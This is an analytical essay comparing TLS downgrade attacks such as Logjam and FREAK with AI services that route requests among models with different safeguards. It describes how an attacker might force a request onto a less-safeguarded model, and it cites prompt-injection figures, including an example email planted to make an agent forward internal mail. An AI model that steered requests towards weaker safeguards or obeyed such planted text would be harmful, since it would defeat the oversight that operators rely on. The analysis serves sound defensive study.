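# Downgrade attacks on AI systems that route queries between models of differing safety

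## How secure connections and AI services choose among options

Many AI services have several models and choose one for each request based on cost, difficulty or the result of a safety check. A browser and a server make a similar choice when they start an encrypted connection, agreeing on an encryption method they both support. Attackers have repeatedly interfered with that choice and made honest browsers and servers use a weak method that neither wanted. The question is whether attackers can do the same to an AI service's choice of model, and whether the defences engineers built for encryption would help.

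### Choosing the encryption for a connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS), whose older versions were called SSL, is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Every connection starts with a handshake, a short exchange of messages in which a client (usually a browser or an app) and a server choose a protocol version and a set of algorithms. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2008) specifies the form of the handshake that is easiest to follow step by step. TLS 1.3 has since replaced version 1.2 as the current standard, but most published attacks on the handshake concern version 1.2 and its predecessors.

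In the first message, the client states the highest protocol version it supports and lists its cipher suites in order of preference. A cipher suite is a set of algorithms for agreeing on a secret key, encrypting the data, detecting changes to the data, and deriving keys. The message also contains a fresh random number. The client sends the whole message unencrypted because the two sides do not yet share a key.

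The server replies with its choice of version and algorithms. It uses the lower of the client's highest version and its own, so a client that supports TLS 1.2 and a server that supports nothing above TLS 1.0 will use TLS 1.0. The server also picks one suite of algorithms from the client's list, and the standard does not require it to follow the client's order of preference. If nothing on the list is acceptable, the server sends a failure alert and closes the connection. Otherwise, its reply includes a second random number, and the two sides move on to agreeing on a key.

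The server normally sends a certificate, which ties its name to a public key, and then whatever values the chosen suite requires. In the Diffie–Hellman method, a common choice, the server sends a prime number p, a base g, and the remainder when g, raised to a private exponent, is divided by p. It signs these values together with the two random numbers so that the client can check where they came from. For example, suppose p is 23 and g is 5. A server with the private exponent 6 sends 5⁶ mod 23, which is 8, and a client with the private exponent 7 sends back 5⁷ mod 23, which is 17. Each side then raises the number it received to its own exponent, so the server computes 17⁶ mod 23 and the client computes 8⁷ mod 23, and both get 12. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 17, but neither exponent. With a prime this small, anyone could find the exponents by trying them all. Real connections use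 primes hundreds of digits long, and a prime that is too short gives poor protection even though the steps of the exchange are the same.

Both sides turn the shared number and the two random numbers into a 48-byte master secret, from which they derive the encryption keys. One step remains. Each side sends a closing message, which the standard calls Finished, containing a value computed as follows:

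verify_data = PRF(master_secret, label, Hash(handshake_messages))

Here Hash condenses all the handshake messages so far into a short fingerprint, the label marks whether the client or the server is sending, and PRF is a function whose output nobody can predict without the master secret. The result is normally 12 bytes long. The receiver computes the value from its own copy of the messages and compares the two. If someone altered the client's list of suites on the way, the values don't match and the connection ends. The client and server each check the other's value this way, and they exchange real data only if both checks succeed. The check covers the whole negotiation, but it comes last and depends on the secret the negotiation has just produced.

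Servers and clients keep supporting weak options mainly for compatibility. The two ends of a connection come from different makers and often from different years, so if a server drops an old suite, clients that support nothing newer get an error instead of a web page. Dierks and Rescorla list interoperability second among the goals of TLS, after security and before extensibility and efficiency. They also name one suite that every compliant application must support unless a more specific standard requires otherwise, so that both ends have at least one suite in common. Alashwali and Rasmussen (2018), in *What's in a Downgrade?*, observe that protocol developers tend to keep supporting weak versions and algorithms mainly to preserve compatibility. Support for key exchange with 512-bit primes, for example, later made the Logjam attack possible.

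### Choosing the model for a request

AI services keep several models mostly because models differ in price. In 2024, Anthropic charged $1.25 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output from Claude 3 Haiku, its small model, and $75 for the same amount from the larger Claude 3 Opus. Many requests are easy enough for the small model, and a service that can identify those requests saves a great deal of money.

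A router is a component that reads a request and decides which of several models will answer it. The predictive kind makes this decision before any model has produced an answer. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, gave the two-model case a simple form that later work still uses. For each request q, the router estimates the probability that the expensive model would give the better answer. It then compares the estimate with a threshold α, a number between 0 and 1:

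- if P(expensive model answers better | q) ≥ α, use the expensive model;
- otherwise, use the cheap one.

In an invented example, an answer costs 0.1 cents from the cheap model and 2 cents from the expensive one, and the operator has set the threshold α at 0.6. The router receives four requests and estimates a probability of 0.10 for a question about the capital of Portugal, 0.40 for a polite letter to a landlord, 0.60 for a fault in a computer program and 0.85 for a mathematical proof. The first two go to the cheap model and the last two to the expensive one, since 0.60 meets the threshold. The bill is 4.2 cents, against 8 cents if the expensive model had answered all four. Raising α to 0.7 sends the program fault to the cheap model and cuts the bill to 2.3 cents. Lowering α to 0.3 instead sends the letter to the expensive model and raises the bill to 6.1 cents.

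In the first case, the expensive model handled half the requests but accounted for about 95 per cent of the cost. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) cautions against confusing these two shares, because researchers usually report the share of requests, while the money saved depends on the prices of the two models.

The estimate comes from a small trained model. Ong and colleagues started with about 80,000 contests on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Any given pair of models had few votes, so they sorted the models into ten tiers by their scores on the site. They treated the top two tiers as "strong" and the third as "weak", and trained several kinds of router to predict from the question alone which class would win. The best router cut costs by more than half on some standard tests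 with little loss of quality.

In this rule, the "better" answer is the one people prefer or, in some of the added training data, the one that is correct or that another model judges superior. The formula does not include how reliably each model withholds harmful help, so this can affect the router only to the extent that it affected the votes and labels. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues explain in *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) that operators set the threshold, α, in advance by running the router on a sample of typical traffic and adjusting it until the balance of cost and quality suits them. The threshold is therefore the same for every request, and a request's wording can influence the choice of model only through the estimate.

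Commercial routers often choose among more than two models. In its default mode, Microsoft's router predicts the quality of each model's answer, then picks the cheapest model that comes within a small margin of the best (1 to 2 per cent in the company's example). A cost-saving mode widens the margin to 5 or 6 per cent, and another mode always picks the model with the highest quality. The models can come from different companies. Microsoft lists GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from the Chinese company DeepSeek. ChatGPT gained a router with GPT-5 in 2025. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how it sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI later removed the router for free users and subscribers to the cheapest plan, according to The Decoder.

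A cascade tries models in order, usually from cheap to expensive, and stops when an answer is good enough. Unlike a router, it doesn't have to predict how well a model will do, because it evaluates each answer after the model gives it. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes a historical example built from commercial models of the time. After each answer, a small scoring model takes the question and answer and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how reliable the answer looks. If the score exceeds the threshold for that position in the sequence, the user gets the answer. Otherwise, the system tries the next model.

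Chen and colleagues tested a cascade that predicted from financial headlines which way the price of gold would move. It ran from GPT-J to J1-L to GPT-4, with a threshold of 0.96 after the first model and 0.37 after the second. If the scorer gave GPT-J's answer 0.90 and J1-L's answer 0.50 (invented scores), the cascade would reject the first, accept the second and never call GPT-4. An optimisation procedure chose the order and thresholds to maximise accuracy on a budget of one-fifth the cost of using GPT-4 alone. The resulting cascade met that budget and was 1.5 per cent more accurate than GPT-4. It could be more accurate because a cheaper model was right where GPT-4 was wrong on about 6 per cent of the headlines.

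Because a cascade escalates only after a model has tried the request, a hard request adds the cost of every failed attempt. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out that the savings shrink when the cheap model fails often, since each failure requires a full run of the expensive one. Some cascades can also stop without an answer. In the design that *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) studies, each model has a second threshold, and the cascade stops when confidence falls below it.

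Routers and cascades of this kind are meant to save money. The two remaining ways of choosing a model are meant to improve safety, and they build on the safeguards that AI companies put around their models. One safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Another is the safety classifier, a separate automated check that flags requests or answers in a forbidden area. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes both layers for GPT-5.6, with protections trained into the model and real-time checks alongside it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get harmful help out of a model despite such safeguards.

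A safety switch detects sensitive topics and moves the conversation to a model that the company thinks will handle them better. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced one for ChatGPT. When the system detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and applied message by message. By October, OpenAI (2025) had revised its judgement of which model was best and was sending such conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice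 to the system.

A fallback sends a request to a second model after the first model, or a check on it, has declined the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for software developers, describes how the service can rerun a request on another Claude model after a safety classifier declines it. Only such a refusal triggers the fallback, so if the first model is overloaded, the developer gets an error. When an extra safety check delays a cybersecurity or biology request, OpenAI may offer to retry it on a faster, less capable model, and switches only if the user accepts.

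OpenAI uses "fallback" more loosely, to include the switch to another model when a ChatGPT user reaches a usage limit. A fallback in the strict sense follows a refusal, so it concerns exactly the requests that a model or classifier has judged too risky to answer.

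## What a downgrade attack is

In a downgrade attack, an attacker interferes with a choice among options so that the parties use a weaker option than they otherwise would have. The term comes from research on protocols such as TLS, where each option is called a mode and is a particular combination of version, algorithms and key length.

Alashwali and Rasmussen assume the attacker is a man in the middle, an outsider who can read, change, drop or insert messages between the client and the server. The attacker can also connect to several servers at once and has enough computing power to break weak cryptography but not strong.

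### Fifteen attacks on TLS

Alashwali and Rasmussen classified fifteen published attacks on versions of the protocol from SSL 2.0 to a draft of TLS 1.3. They described each attack under four headings: what the attacker downgrades (the element), the flaw that makes this possible (the vulnerability), what the attacker does to the messages (the method), and the result (the damage).

The downgraded element can be an algorithm, a protocol version or the whole encryption layer. SSL 2.0 had no check on the handshake messages, so an attacker could edit the list of cipher suites to leave only the weakest, which on some connections could mean no encryption at all. SSL 3.0 added the closing check on the whole exchange, but many servers still supported SSL 2.0. An attacker could change the version number in the client's first message from 3.0 to 2.0, which removed the check. Other attacks prevent the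 use of TLS altogether. For example, an attacker can strip the offer of encryption from a mail connection so that the mail travels as plain text.

Vulnerabilities can lie in the implementation, the design or the trust model. An implementation flaw is a mistake in one maker's software, and correcting the software removes it. A design flaw is in the specification, so software that follows the specification correctly still has it. FREAK exploits an implementation flaw and Logjam exploits a design flaw; both are described below. The trust model covers the arrangements around the protocol, such as who shares keys with whom. An attack called DROWN depends on a modern server sharing its key with an SSL 2.0 server.

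An attacker can modify messages, drop them or inject new ones. Both SSL attacks above modify messages. POODLE drops the client's opening message until the client retries with an older version. An attack on the tenth draft of TLS 1.3 injected a message. In that draft, a server could ask a client to start again with a different Diffie–Hellman group (a prime p and a base g). An attacker could send this request in the server's name and push the two sides towards a group that both ranked lower.

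Alashwali and Rasmussen also classify proxies under injection. A proxy splits one encrypted connection into two and negotiates the second itself, so the client cannot control which options are used beyond the proxy. They cite measurements in which 10 to 40 per cent of proxied connections offered options already known to be broken.

A downgrade attack either breaks security or weakens it. It breaks security when the attacker can defeat TLS's secrecy, proof of identity or protection against changes. It weakens security when the parties settle on a mode they should not prefer but nobody can yet break. The attack on the TLS 1.3 draft only weakens security, because every group the draft allowed was still sound.

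The other example of weakened security concerns temporary keys. Many connections use a new temporary key each time, so that someone who steals the server's long-term key cannot decrypt old traffic. An attacker could make faulty clients fall back on the long-term key by dropping the message that carries the temporary one. The attacker cannot read the traffic yet, but can record it and decrypt it if the long-term key ever leaks.

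The other thirteen attacks count as broken security. That proportion is high partly because Alashwali and Rasmussen mostly assumed the worst case for the nine of the fifteen attacks that researchers had not carried out. Seven of those nine were theoretical, and two were inferred from measurements of real traffic.

### Logjam, message by message

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong cryptography. To comply, SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included "export-grade" suites, which limited Diffie–Hellman primes to 512 bits. The restrictions later lapsed, but many servers kept the suites for old clients. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2015) showed that this was unsafe by presenting an attack called Logjam. Operators had thought the suites were safe to keep because modern browsers neither offered nor accepted them. Logjam works as follows.

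1. The client sends its random number and its list of suites, which includes ordinary Diffie–Hellman. The attacker replaces the list with export-grade Diffie–Hellman and passes the message on. The server concludes that this client can do nothing better.
2. The server replies with its own random number and the name of the export-grade suite. The attacker changes the name to ordinary Diffie–Hellman. The client concludes that the server has accepted one of its proposals.
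3. The server sends its certificate, followed by a signed message containing a 512-bit prime p, a base g and the value gᵇ mod p, where b is its private exponent. The attacker leaves all of this alone. The signature is genuine, so the client takes the short prime to be the server's choice for ordinary Diffie–Hellman.
4. The client replies as usual with gᵃ mod p, where a is its own private exponent. The attacker works out b from the server's value and can then compute the shared number just as the server does. The master secret and the encryption keys follow from it.
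5. The attacker computes the closing Finished value over the messages as the client saw them, and sends it to the client. The client's check succeeds. From then on, the attacker can read and write everything on the connection while posing as the server.

The fourth step is easy to follow with the small numbers used earlier, where p was 23, g was 5 and the server sent 8. The attacker computes the powers of 5, keeping the remainder after division by 23, and gets 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and 8. The sixth result matches what the server sent, so the server's exponent is 6. The attacker then raises the client's value, 17, to the sixth power, takes the remainder again and gets 12, the number that was meant to be secret between the client and server. For a 512-bit prime, the attacker needs a much faster method than trying every power, but uses the exponent in the same way.

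Two safeguards in the handshake might have stopped this. One is the server's signature, which covers the following values:

signature = sign(client's random number, server's random number, p, g, gᵇ mod p)

The signed message omits the name of the suite and has the same form in an export-grade exchange as in an ordinary one. The signature therefore proves that the real server produced these numbers for this handshake, but not which suite the server had chosen. If the server had signed the name as well, the client would have seen a suite it never offered. Adrian and colleagues note that this would have prevented Logjam and several related attacks. The client could still have rejected the prime for being too short, but most popular browsers accepted anything of 512 bits or more. They raised that minimum after Logjam.

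The other safeguard is the Finished check, which compares the client's and server's records of the handshake. Those records now differ, so a reliable comparison would expose the attack. But the key for the check is the master secret, which comes from the 512-bit exchange that the attacker chose and has just broken, so the check is no stronger than that exchange. The attacker doesn't need to satisfy the server, because taking over the client's side of the connection is enough.

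The attack works only if the attacker finds b before the client gives up waiting. The best known method for primes of this kind, the number field sieve, has four stages, and the first three depend only on the prime. An attacker can therefore do most of the work in advance and reuse it against every server with the same prime. Adrian and colleagues spent seven days on each prime, using idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for part of the work. After that, finding each exponent took a median of 70 seconds, with a range of 34 to 206. The updated version of their paper, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), reports that by 2017 newer software and hardware had cut the seven days to about two.

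Seventy seconds is a long time to hold up a handshake, but attackers had several ways around the delay. Command-line programs often run unattended and wait for a long time or indefinitely. Firefox reset its timer whenever it received a TLS warning message, so an attacker could keep it waiting by sending more warnings. Some browsers used False Start, a feature that lets the client send its first request before the server's Finished message arrives. An attacker could record that request, which often contains a password or login cookie, and decrypt it later.

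The attack was practical on a large scale because servers shared primes. In March 2015, Adrian and colleagues scanned 539,000 encrypted sites among the million most popular web domains and found that 8.4 per cent supported export-grade Diffie–Hellman. Logjam applied to 3.4 per cent of all servers with certificates that browsers trust. Of the vulnerable popular sites, 82 per cent used one prime that came with the Apache web server, and 10 per cent used another. Two weeks of advance computation was therefore enough to attack about 7.8 per cent of the popular sites.

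### FREAK

FREAK, another attack from the same period, exploits a programming mistake to produce almost the same result. It targets RSA key exchange, in which the client encrypts a secret with the public key in the server's certificate. That is normally the only key the server sends, but in the export-grade version it also sends a temporary 512-bit key, which the client uses instead.

The attacker changes the client's request from ordinary RSA to export-grade RSA, then changes the server's answer back, as in Logjam. The client therefore proceeds with an ordinary RSA exchange, which uses no temporary key, so it should stop when one arrives. Several widely used programs instead accepted this weak key and used it in place of the strong key from the certificate. The attacker factors the weak key, recovers the client's secret and forges the Finished message.

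Adrian and colleagues compare the effort the two attacks require. Factoring a FREAK key took several hours on ordinary hardware, and the result was useful only until that server made a new key, typically when it restarted. Logjam affected fewer servers, but the advance computation for a prime could be reused indefinitely against every server that used it. A software update that makes clients reject the unexpected message stops FREAK, but a client that fully follows the TLS 1.2 specification can still be vulnerable to Logjam.

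### A formal definition

*Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) gives a definition precise enough for proving that a protocol resists such attacks. Each party has a configuration, which records the versions, algorithms and keys it will accept and its order of preference among them. A function called Nego takes the two configurations and returns the mode that the parties would settle on if nobody interfered. The protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker cannot make them finish in any other mode.

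In symbols, let π be one side's session, with configuration C, and let S be the configuration of the party it is talking to. The session has been downgraded if

complete(π) = true, DP(C, S) holds, and mode(π) ≠ Nego(C, S).

The first condition is that the handshake finished successfully. DP, the downgrade-protection predicate, specifies which pairs of configurations the protocol is meant to protect. The definition also requires that the two sessions belong together, which in TLS means that they share the same pair of random numbers. An attacker's advantage is the probability of leaving at least one session downgraded, and a security proof shows that this probability is negligible.

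In Logjam, C might allow ordinary Diffie–Hellman with any prime of at least 512 bits. S might allow ordinary Diffie–Hellman with a 1,024-bit prime and export-grade Diffie–Hellman with a 512-bit prime, a common arrangement at the time. Nego(C, S) is then ordinary Diffie–Hellman with the 1,024-bit prime. Under attack, the client finishes with the 512-bit prime, so the mode differs from Nego(C, S) and the session counts as downgraded.

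FREAK exploits faulty software to violate a more basic requirement, which Bhargavan and colleagues call negotiation correctness. Whenever a session finishes, its mode must be one that its own configuration could have produced with some partner. For example, a client with export-grade RSA switched off should never use an export-grade key, whatever it connects to.

The definition is based on the parties' own preferences rather than on strength, so it counts any forced departure from those preferences, even to an option that an outside expert would rate equally good. Whether an attack counts as a downgrade therefore depends on how the parties' configurations are read. Bhargavan and colleagues give the example of a simple protocol in which one party proposes a list of groups and the other picks one and signs its choice, but not the list. If both parties support a strong group and a weak one,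 an attacker can delete the strong group from the list, and the parties will use the weak one. This is a downgrade if they prefer the strong group. But the definition can be relaxed so that Nego returns a set of equally acceptable modes, and if that set includes both groups, the same interference no longer counts.

Much also depends on which pairs of configurations DP covers. Ideally, a party would be protected whatever its partner supports. Bhargavan and colleagues prove a result close to this for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, when both sides authenticate with public keys. Each side signs all the messages that determine the mode, so a client configured to accept only genuine keys and strong signature algorithms is safe even if the server also supports weak options. In TLS 1.2, by contrast, a client that accepts short primes has no protection against a downgrade if the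 server supports them too, so any proof for TLS 1.2 has to exclude such pairs from DP.

Bhargavan and colleagues prove that if a protocol meets the definition, modes the two parties would never choose by themselves cannot undermine the authentication of the modes they would choose. A server could therefore keep an old suite for old clients without putting new ones at risk. They also point out that if both parties enable an entirely insecure mode, no cryptographic technique can stop an attacker from moving them to it.

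### Attacks that are not downgrades

Breaking the option that the parties would have chosen anyway is not a downgrade attack. Adrian and colleagues roughly estimated that the advance computation for a 1,024-bit prime, the usual length on the web in 2015, would take 6 million core-years, or a year on special hardware costing about $13 million. The owner of that hardware could have decrypted ordinary connections to 17.9 per cent of popular encrypted sites just by listening, because those connections used the prime without any interference. The remedy is a longer prime, since the negotiation worked as intended and protecting it would not help.

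The same attacker could combine the two kinds of attack. Interfering with handshakes as well would raise the share of popular sites they could attack to 37.1 per cent, because many servers supported the prime but did not normally choose it.

Parties can also choose a weak option without interference from an attacker. Until April 2015, the web server at www.fbi.gov used a 512-bit prime for ordinary Diffie–Hellman, the default in the OpenSSL software. Adrian and colleagues decrypted their own test connections to it without altering any messages. Under the formal definition, Nego itself returned the weak mode. Such cases were rare, and nearly all of the danger from 512-bit primes came from interference with the choice. Of the popular sites scanned in 2015, an eavesdropper who could break every 512-bit prime could have read typical connections to only 118, while an attacker who could also force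 a downgrade could have read those to about 45,100.

Denial of service is also distinct from a downgrade. A man in the middle can always cut a connection, and a clumsy downgrade attempt has the same effect because it fails the Finished check. Bhargavan and colleagues exclude these failures by counting only sessions that finish. But if the client responds to an error by retrying with lower standards, as in POODLE, instead of giving up, an attacker can force a weaker option by blocking a message. With False Start, even a failed handshake can be more than a denial of service, because the client may already have sent a password.

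### Conditions common to every downgrade attack

Two features that make Logjam memorable are missing from some of the other attacks. In Logjam, the client has a false belief about which suite the server chose, but when an attacker forces a connection from SSL 3.0 down to SSL 2.0, both sides know which version they are using. They just don't know that they could have had a better one. Nor does the attacker have to be able to break the weaker option, since in two of Alashwali and Rasmussen's fifteen cases nobody could do so at the time. The conditions that do hold in every case are these:

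1. The parties have more than one option, and without interference they would have used a better one.
2. At least one party still supports the weaker option, or its software accepts that option by mistake.
3. The attacker can influence the information on which the choice depends, by changing a message, suppressing one or sending a false one.
4. No check stops the weaker choice in time. The check may be absent, may omit the message that matters, may rely on the very option that the attacker has weakened, or may lead only to another attempt at a lower standard.
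5. At least one party goes on to use the weaker option and sends data that it meant to protect.

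## What it means for one model to be weaker than another

A downgrade attack requires one option to be weaker than another. In TLS, the weaker option is the one that takes an attacker less work to break. For example, a 512-bit prime is weaker than a 1,024-bit one for every client, server and message.

One AI model can be weaker than another in at least two senses. It can be less capable at tasks, or its safeguards can be less reliable at withholding harmful help. A model can be weaker in one sense and stronger in the other.

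### Capability and safeguards

Anthropic sells one model in two forms that differ only in their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model acquires in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those areas, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current pair.

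The safeguards make a large difference to what an attacker can get. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes Mythos 5, an earlier model in the series, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It says Fable 5's safeguards prevent it from offering attackers any such unique ability.

Safeguards can also lower a model's scores on harmless work. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proof. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that none of the tasks concerned cybersecurity, yet Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards had intervened.

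The more capable of two models may be better or worse safeguarded. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it had tested, including the older and less capable Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 does much better than Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, but it cooperated slightly more with misuse in an audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions per model. It was also more likely to accept users' claims of authorisation that it could not check.

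### Two safety switches with different destinations

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built switches that move sensitive requests to another model for safety. OpenAI chose that model mainly based on its safeguards, while Anthropic chose mainly based on capability.

OpenAI first announced its switch for ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress. By the end of September 2025, in a statement that Willison reproduced, Nick Turley described a broader test that covered sensitive and emotional topics. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reported that users got no other notice. It also cited one user's technical review, which found that harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona often triggered the switch. A separate model appeared to handle requests that might be illegal.

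In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* called the models that receive rerouted conversations "safer models" and gave some evidence for choosing them. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared answers from an updated GPT-5 with answers from GPT-4o, an older model that many people still used. They found that GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers in difficult conversations about mental health, 52 per cent fewer in those about self-harm and suicide, and 42 per cent fewer in those about emotional reliance on the chatbot. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but GPT-5 did better in all three categories.

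OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, on thirteen categories of forbidden text. The share of acceptable answers rose in twelve categories and fell from 93.3 to 92.5 per cent on extremism. The share on mental health rose from 27.3 to 92.6 per cent. Accuracy on a separate test of factual questions fell from 46 to 44 per cent. Both drops are small enough to be chance. OpenAI built the safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the large gains exaggerate the difference in ordinary use. Even so, the October version is probably much better for distressed users than the one from seven weeks earlier. That fits OpenAI's decision in October to route some of their conversations to GPT-5 Instant.

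When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic has since passed many flagged requests to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the reasoning for biology. The company's assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so cannot help such a user as much.

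### Why the order is only partial

Where a flagged request goes also depends on its subject. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and policy category, according to the model's capability. The table shows where flagged requests go, based on Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, and the system card for Fable 5.1.

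| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology | Development of frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | no switch | no switch |

Opus 5 is the safer destination for biology requests that Opus 5.5 will not answer, but it passes its own flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long biology research projects, so its safeguards there are similar to those of Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity, Anthropic gave Opus 5 stricter checks than Opus 4.8 has. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, have no safer destination, and the service blocks them.

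Anthropic fits safeguards to capability, so switching to one of its less capable models will often mean switching to one with lighter safeguards. For example, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 cybersecurity safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because it judged Sonnet 5 much less capable than Mythos 5 at cybersecurity tasks.

Tests in which two models swap places are better evidence against a single ranking than the table is. One scale of capability, with a different cut-off for each subject, could produce the table's pattern. With the extra production safeguards switched off, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 per cent of malicious requests in a coding tool and Opus 5 refused 83.6 per cent. But when the models operated a computer, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71 per cent of malicious tasks and Opus 5 refused 93.75 per cent.

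Another example is resistance to planted text, which a third party puts in a web page, file or program for a model to read. Anthropic tested this with its dedicated checks for planted text turned off. In a web browser, attacks succeeded in 0.28 per cent of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 2.09 per cent against Opus 5. In general computer use, the order reversed, with 2.25 per cent against Sonnet 5 and 0.18 per cent against Opus 5. Both tests used fairly small sets of scenarios, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

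Model A is better safeguarded than model B overall only if it is at least as good in every category of request and better in at least one. If each model is better in some category, neither is weaker overall, so the ranking is a partial order. Whether an attacker has forced a downgrade therefore depends on the category of the request.

### Expected harm

Even within one category, a model can be less well safeguarded but also less useful to an attacker. A simple formula weighs the two:

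expected harm = p × u

Here p is the chance that a request gets a harmful answer, and u is how much more useful that answer is to the attacker than what they could get elsewhere. Better safeguards lower p, and lower capability usually lowers u.

Suppose a service moves a request from a capable model with strong safeguards to a less capable one with weaker safeguards. The numbers below are invented, and usefulness is in arbitrary units. In both tasks, a harmful answer from the first model has a usefulness of 100.

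| | Chance of a harmful answer (p) | Usefulness (u) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, either task | 0.02 | 100 | 2 |
| Second model, long research project | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
| Second model, routine piece of code | 0.20 | 50 | 10 |

The second model is ten times as likely to give a harmful answer, so the move reduces expected harm only when its answers are worth less than a tenth as much as the first model's. On the research project, its answers are worth so little that the move halves the expected harm. On the routine code, the same move multiplies the expected harm by five.

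In TLS, u is the same for every option. An attacker who breaks a connection and reads a password gets the same password whether the connection used export-grade RSA, a short Diffie–Hellman prime or anything else. Only the difficulty of breaking the connection varies, so one ranking is enough. Some weak options change when the attacker can read the secret, but they don't make the secret itself less valuable. In the attack on temporary keys, for example, the attacker has to wait for the long-term key to leak.

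How useful a model is to an attacker depends on the attacker as well as the model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower threshold. A model at that level could help a novice a great deal but an expert very little.

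The formula also explains why OpenAI and Anthropic chose different kinds of destination. When someone in distress talks to a chatbot, there is usually no attacker. The danger is that a bad reply will hurt the user, so the second factor is how severe that reply is. There is little reason to expect a less capable model's bad replies to be milder, so it makes sense to choose the model least likely to give one. With weapons or cyberattacks, a less capable model can reduce the harm even if it refuses less often.

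Attacks through planted text are closer to the distress case. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to an outsider. Forwarding mail takes little skill, so the attacker gains about as much from a less capable model. Switching to a model that planted text can steer more easily would therefore raise the expected harm. Anthropic found that Opus 5 resisted planted text better than Opus 4.8, the model that receives Opus 5's flagged cybersecurity requests. Switching to Opus 4.8 could reduce the danger from a hostile user while increasing the danger from text planted in a web page.

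### What the calculation leaves out

The comparison so far assumes that the first model would otherwise have answered. If the service would have refused, the expected harm was zero, so any chance that the second model gives a harmful answer increases the expected harm. Anthropic measured this effect in an audit of about 720 simulated investigations per model. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 without them, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

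Anthropic notes in its defence that the fallback models are less able to give useful help. But at the low scores in this audit, the results mostly reflected whether a model was willing to give slight help, and were a poor measure of how damaging that help was. The audit is therefore evidence that p rises after a fallback, but it barely tests whether u falls by enough to compensate. Safety classifiers also flag harmless requests, so refusing everything they flag would block some requests that a second model could answer.

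Automatic switching may make no difference to a hostile user, because Anthropic lets users turn it off and themselves send a blocked message to a less capable model, such as Opus 4.8. An attacker who plants text in a web page normally cannot choose the model, so a switch could give them access to one they could not otherwise reach.

The calculation also changes if an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the invented example, 50 attempts give a 64 per cent chance with the first model and almost 100 per cent with the second. If the attacker benefits only from the first success, the expected harm on the routine code is then 64 with the first model and 50 with the second. Moving from the first model to the second raised the expected harm fivefold on a single attempt but now lowers it, because repeated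 attempts reduce the first model's advantage in safeguards but not the value of its answers. Real attempts are rarely independent, and each one adds to the risk of detection.

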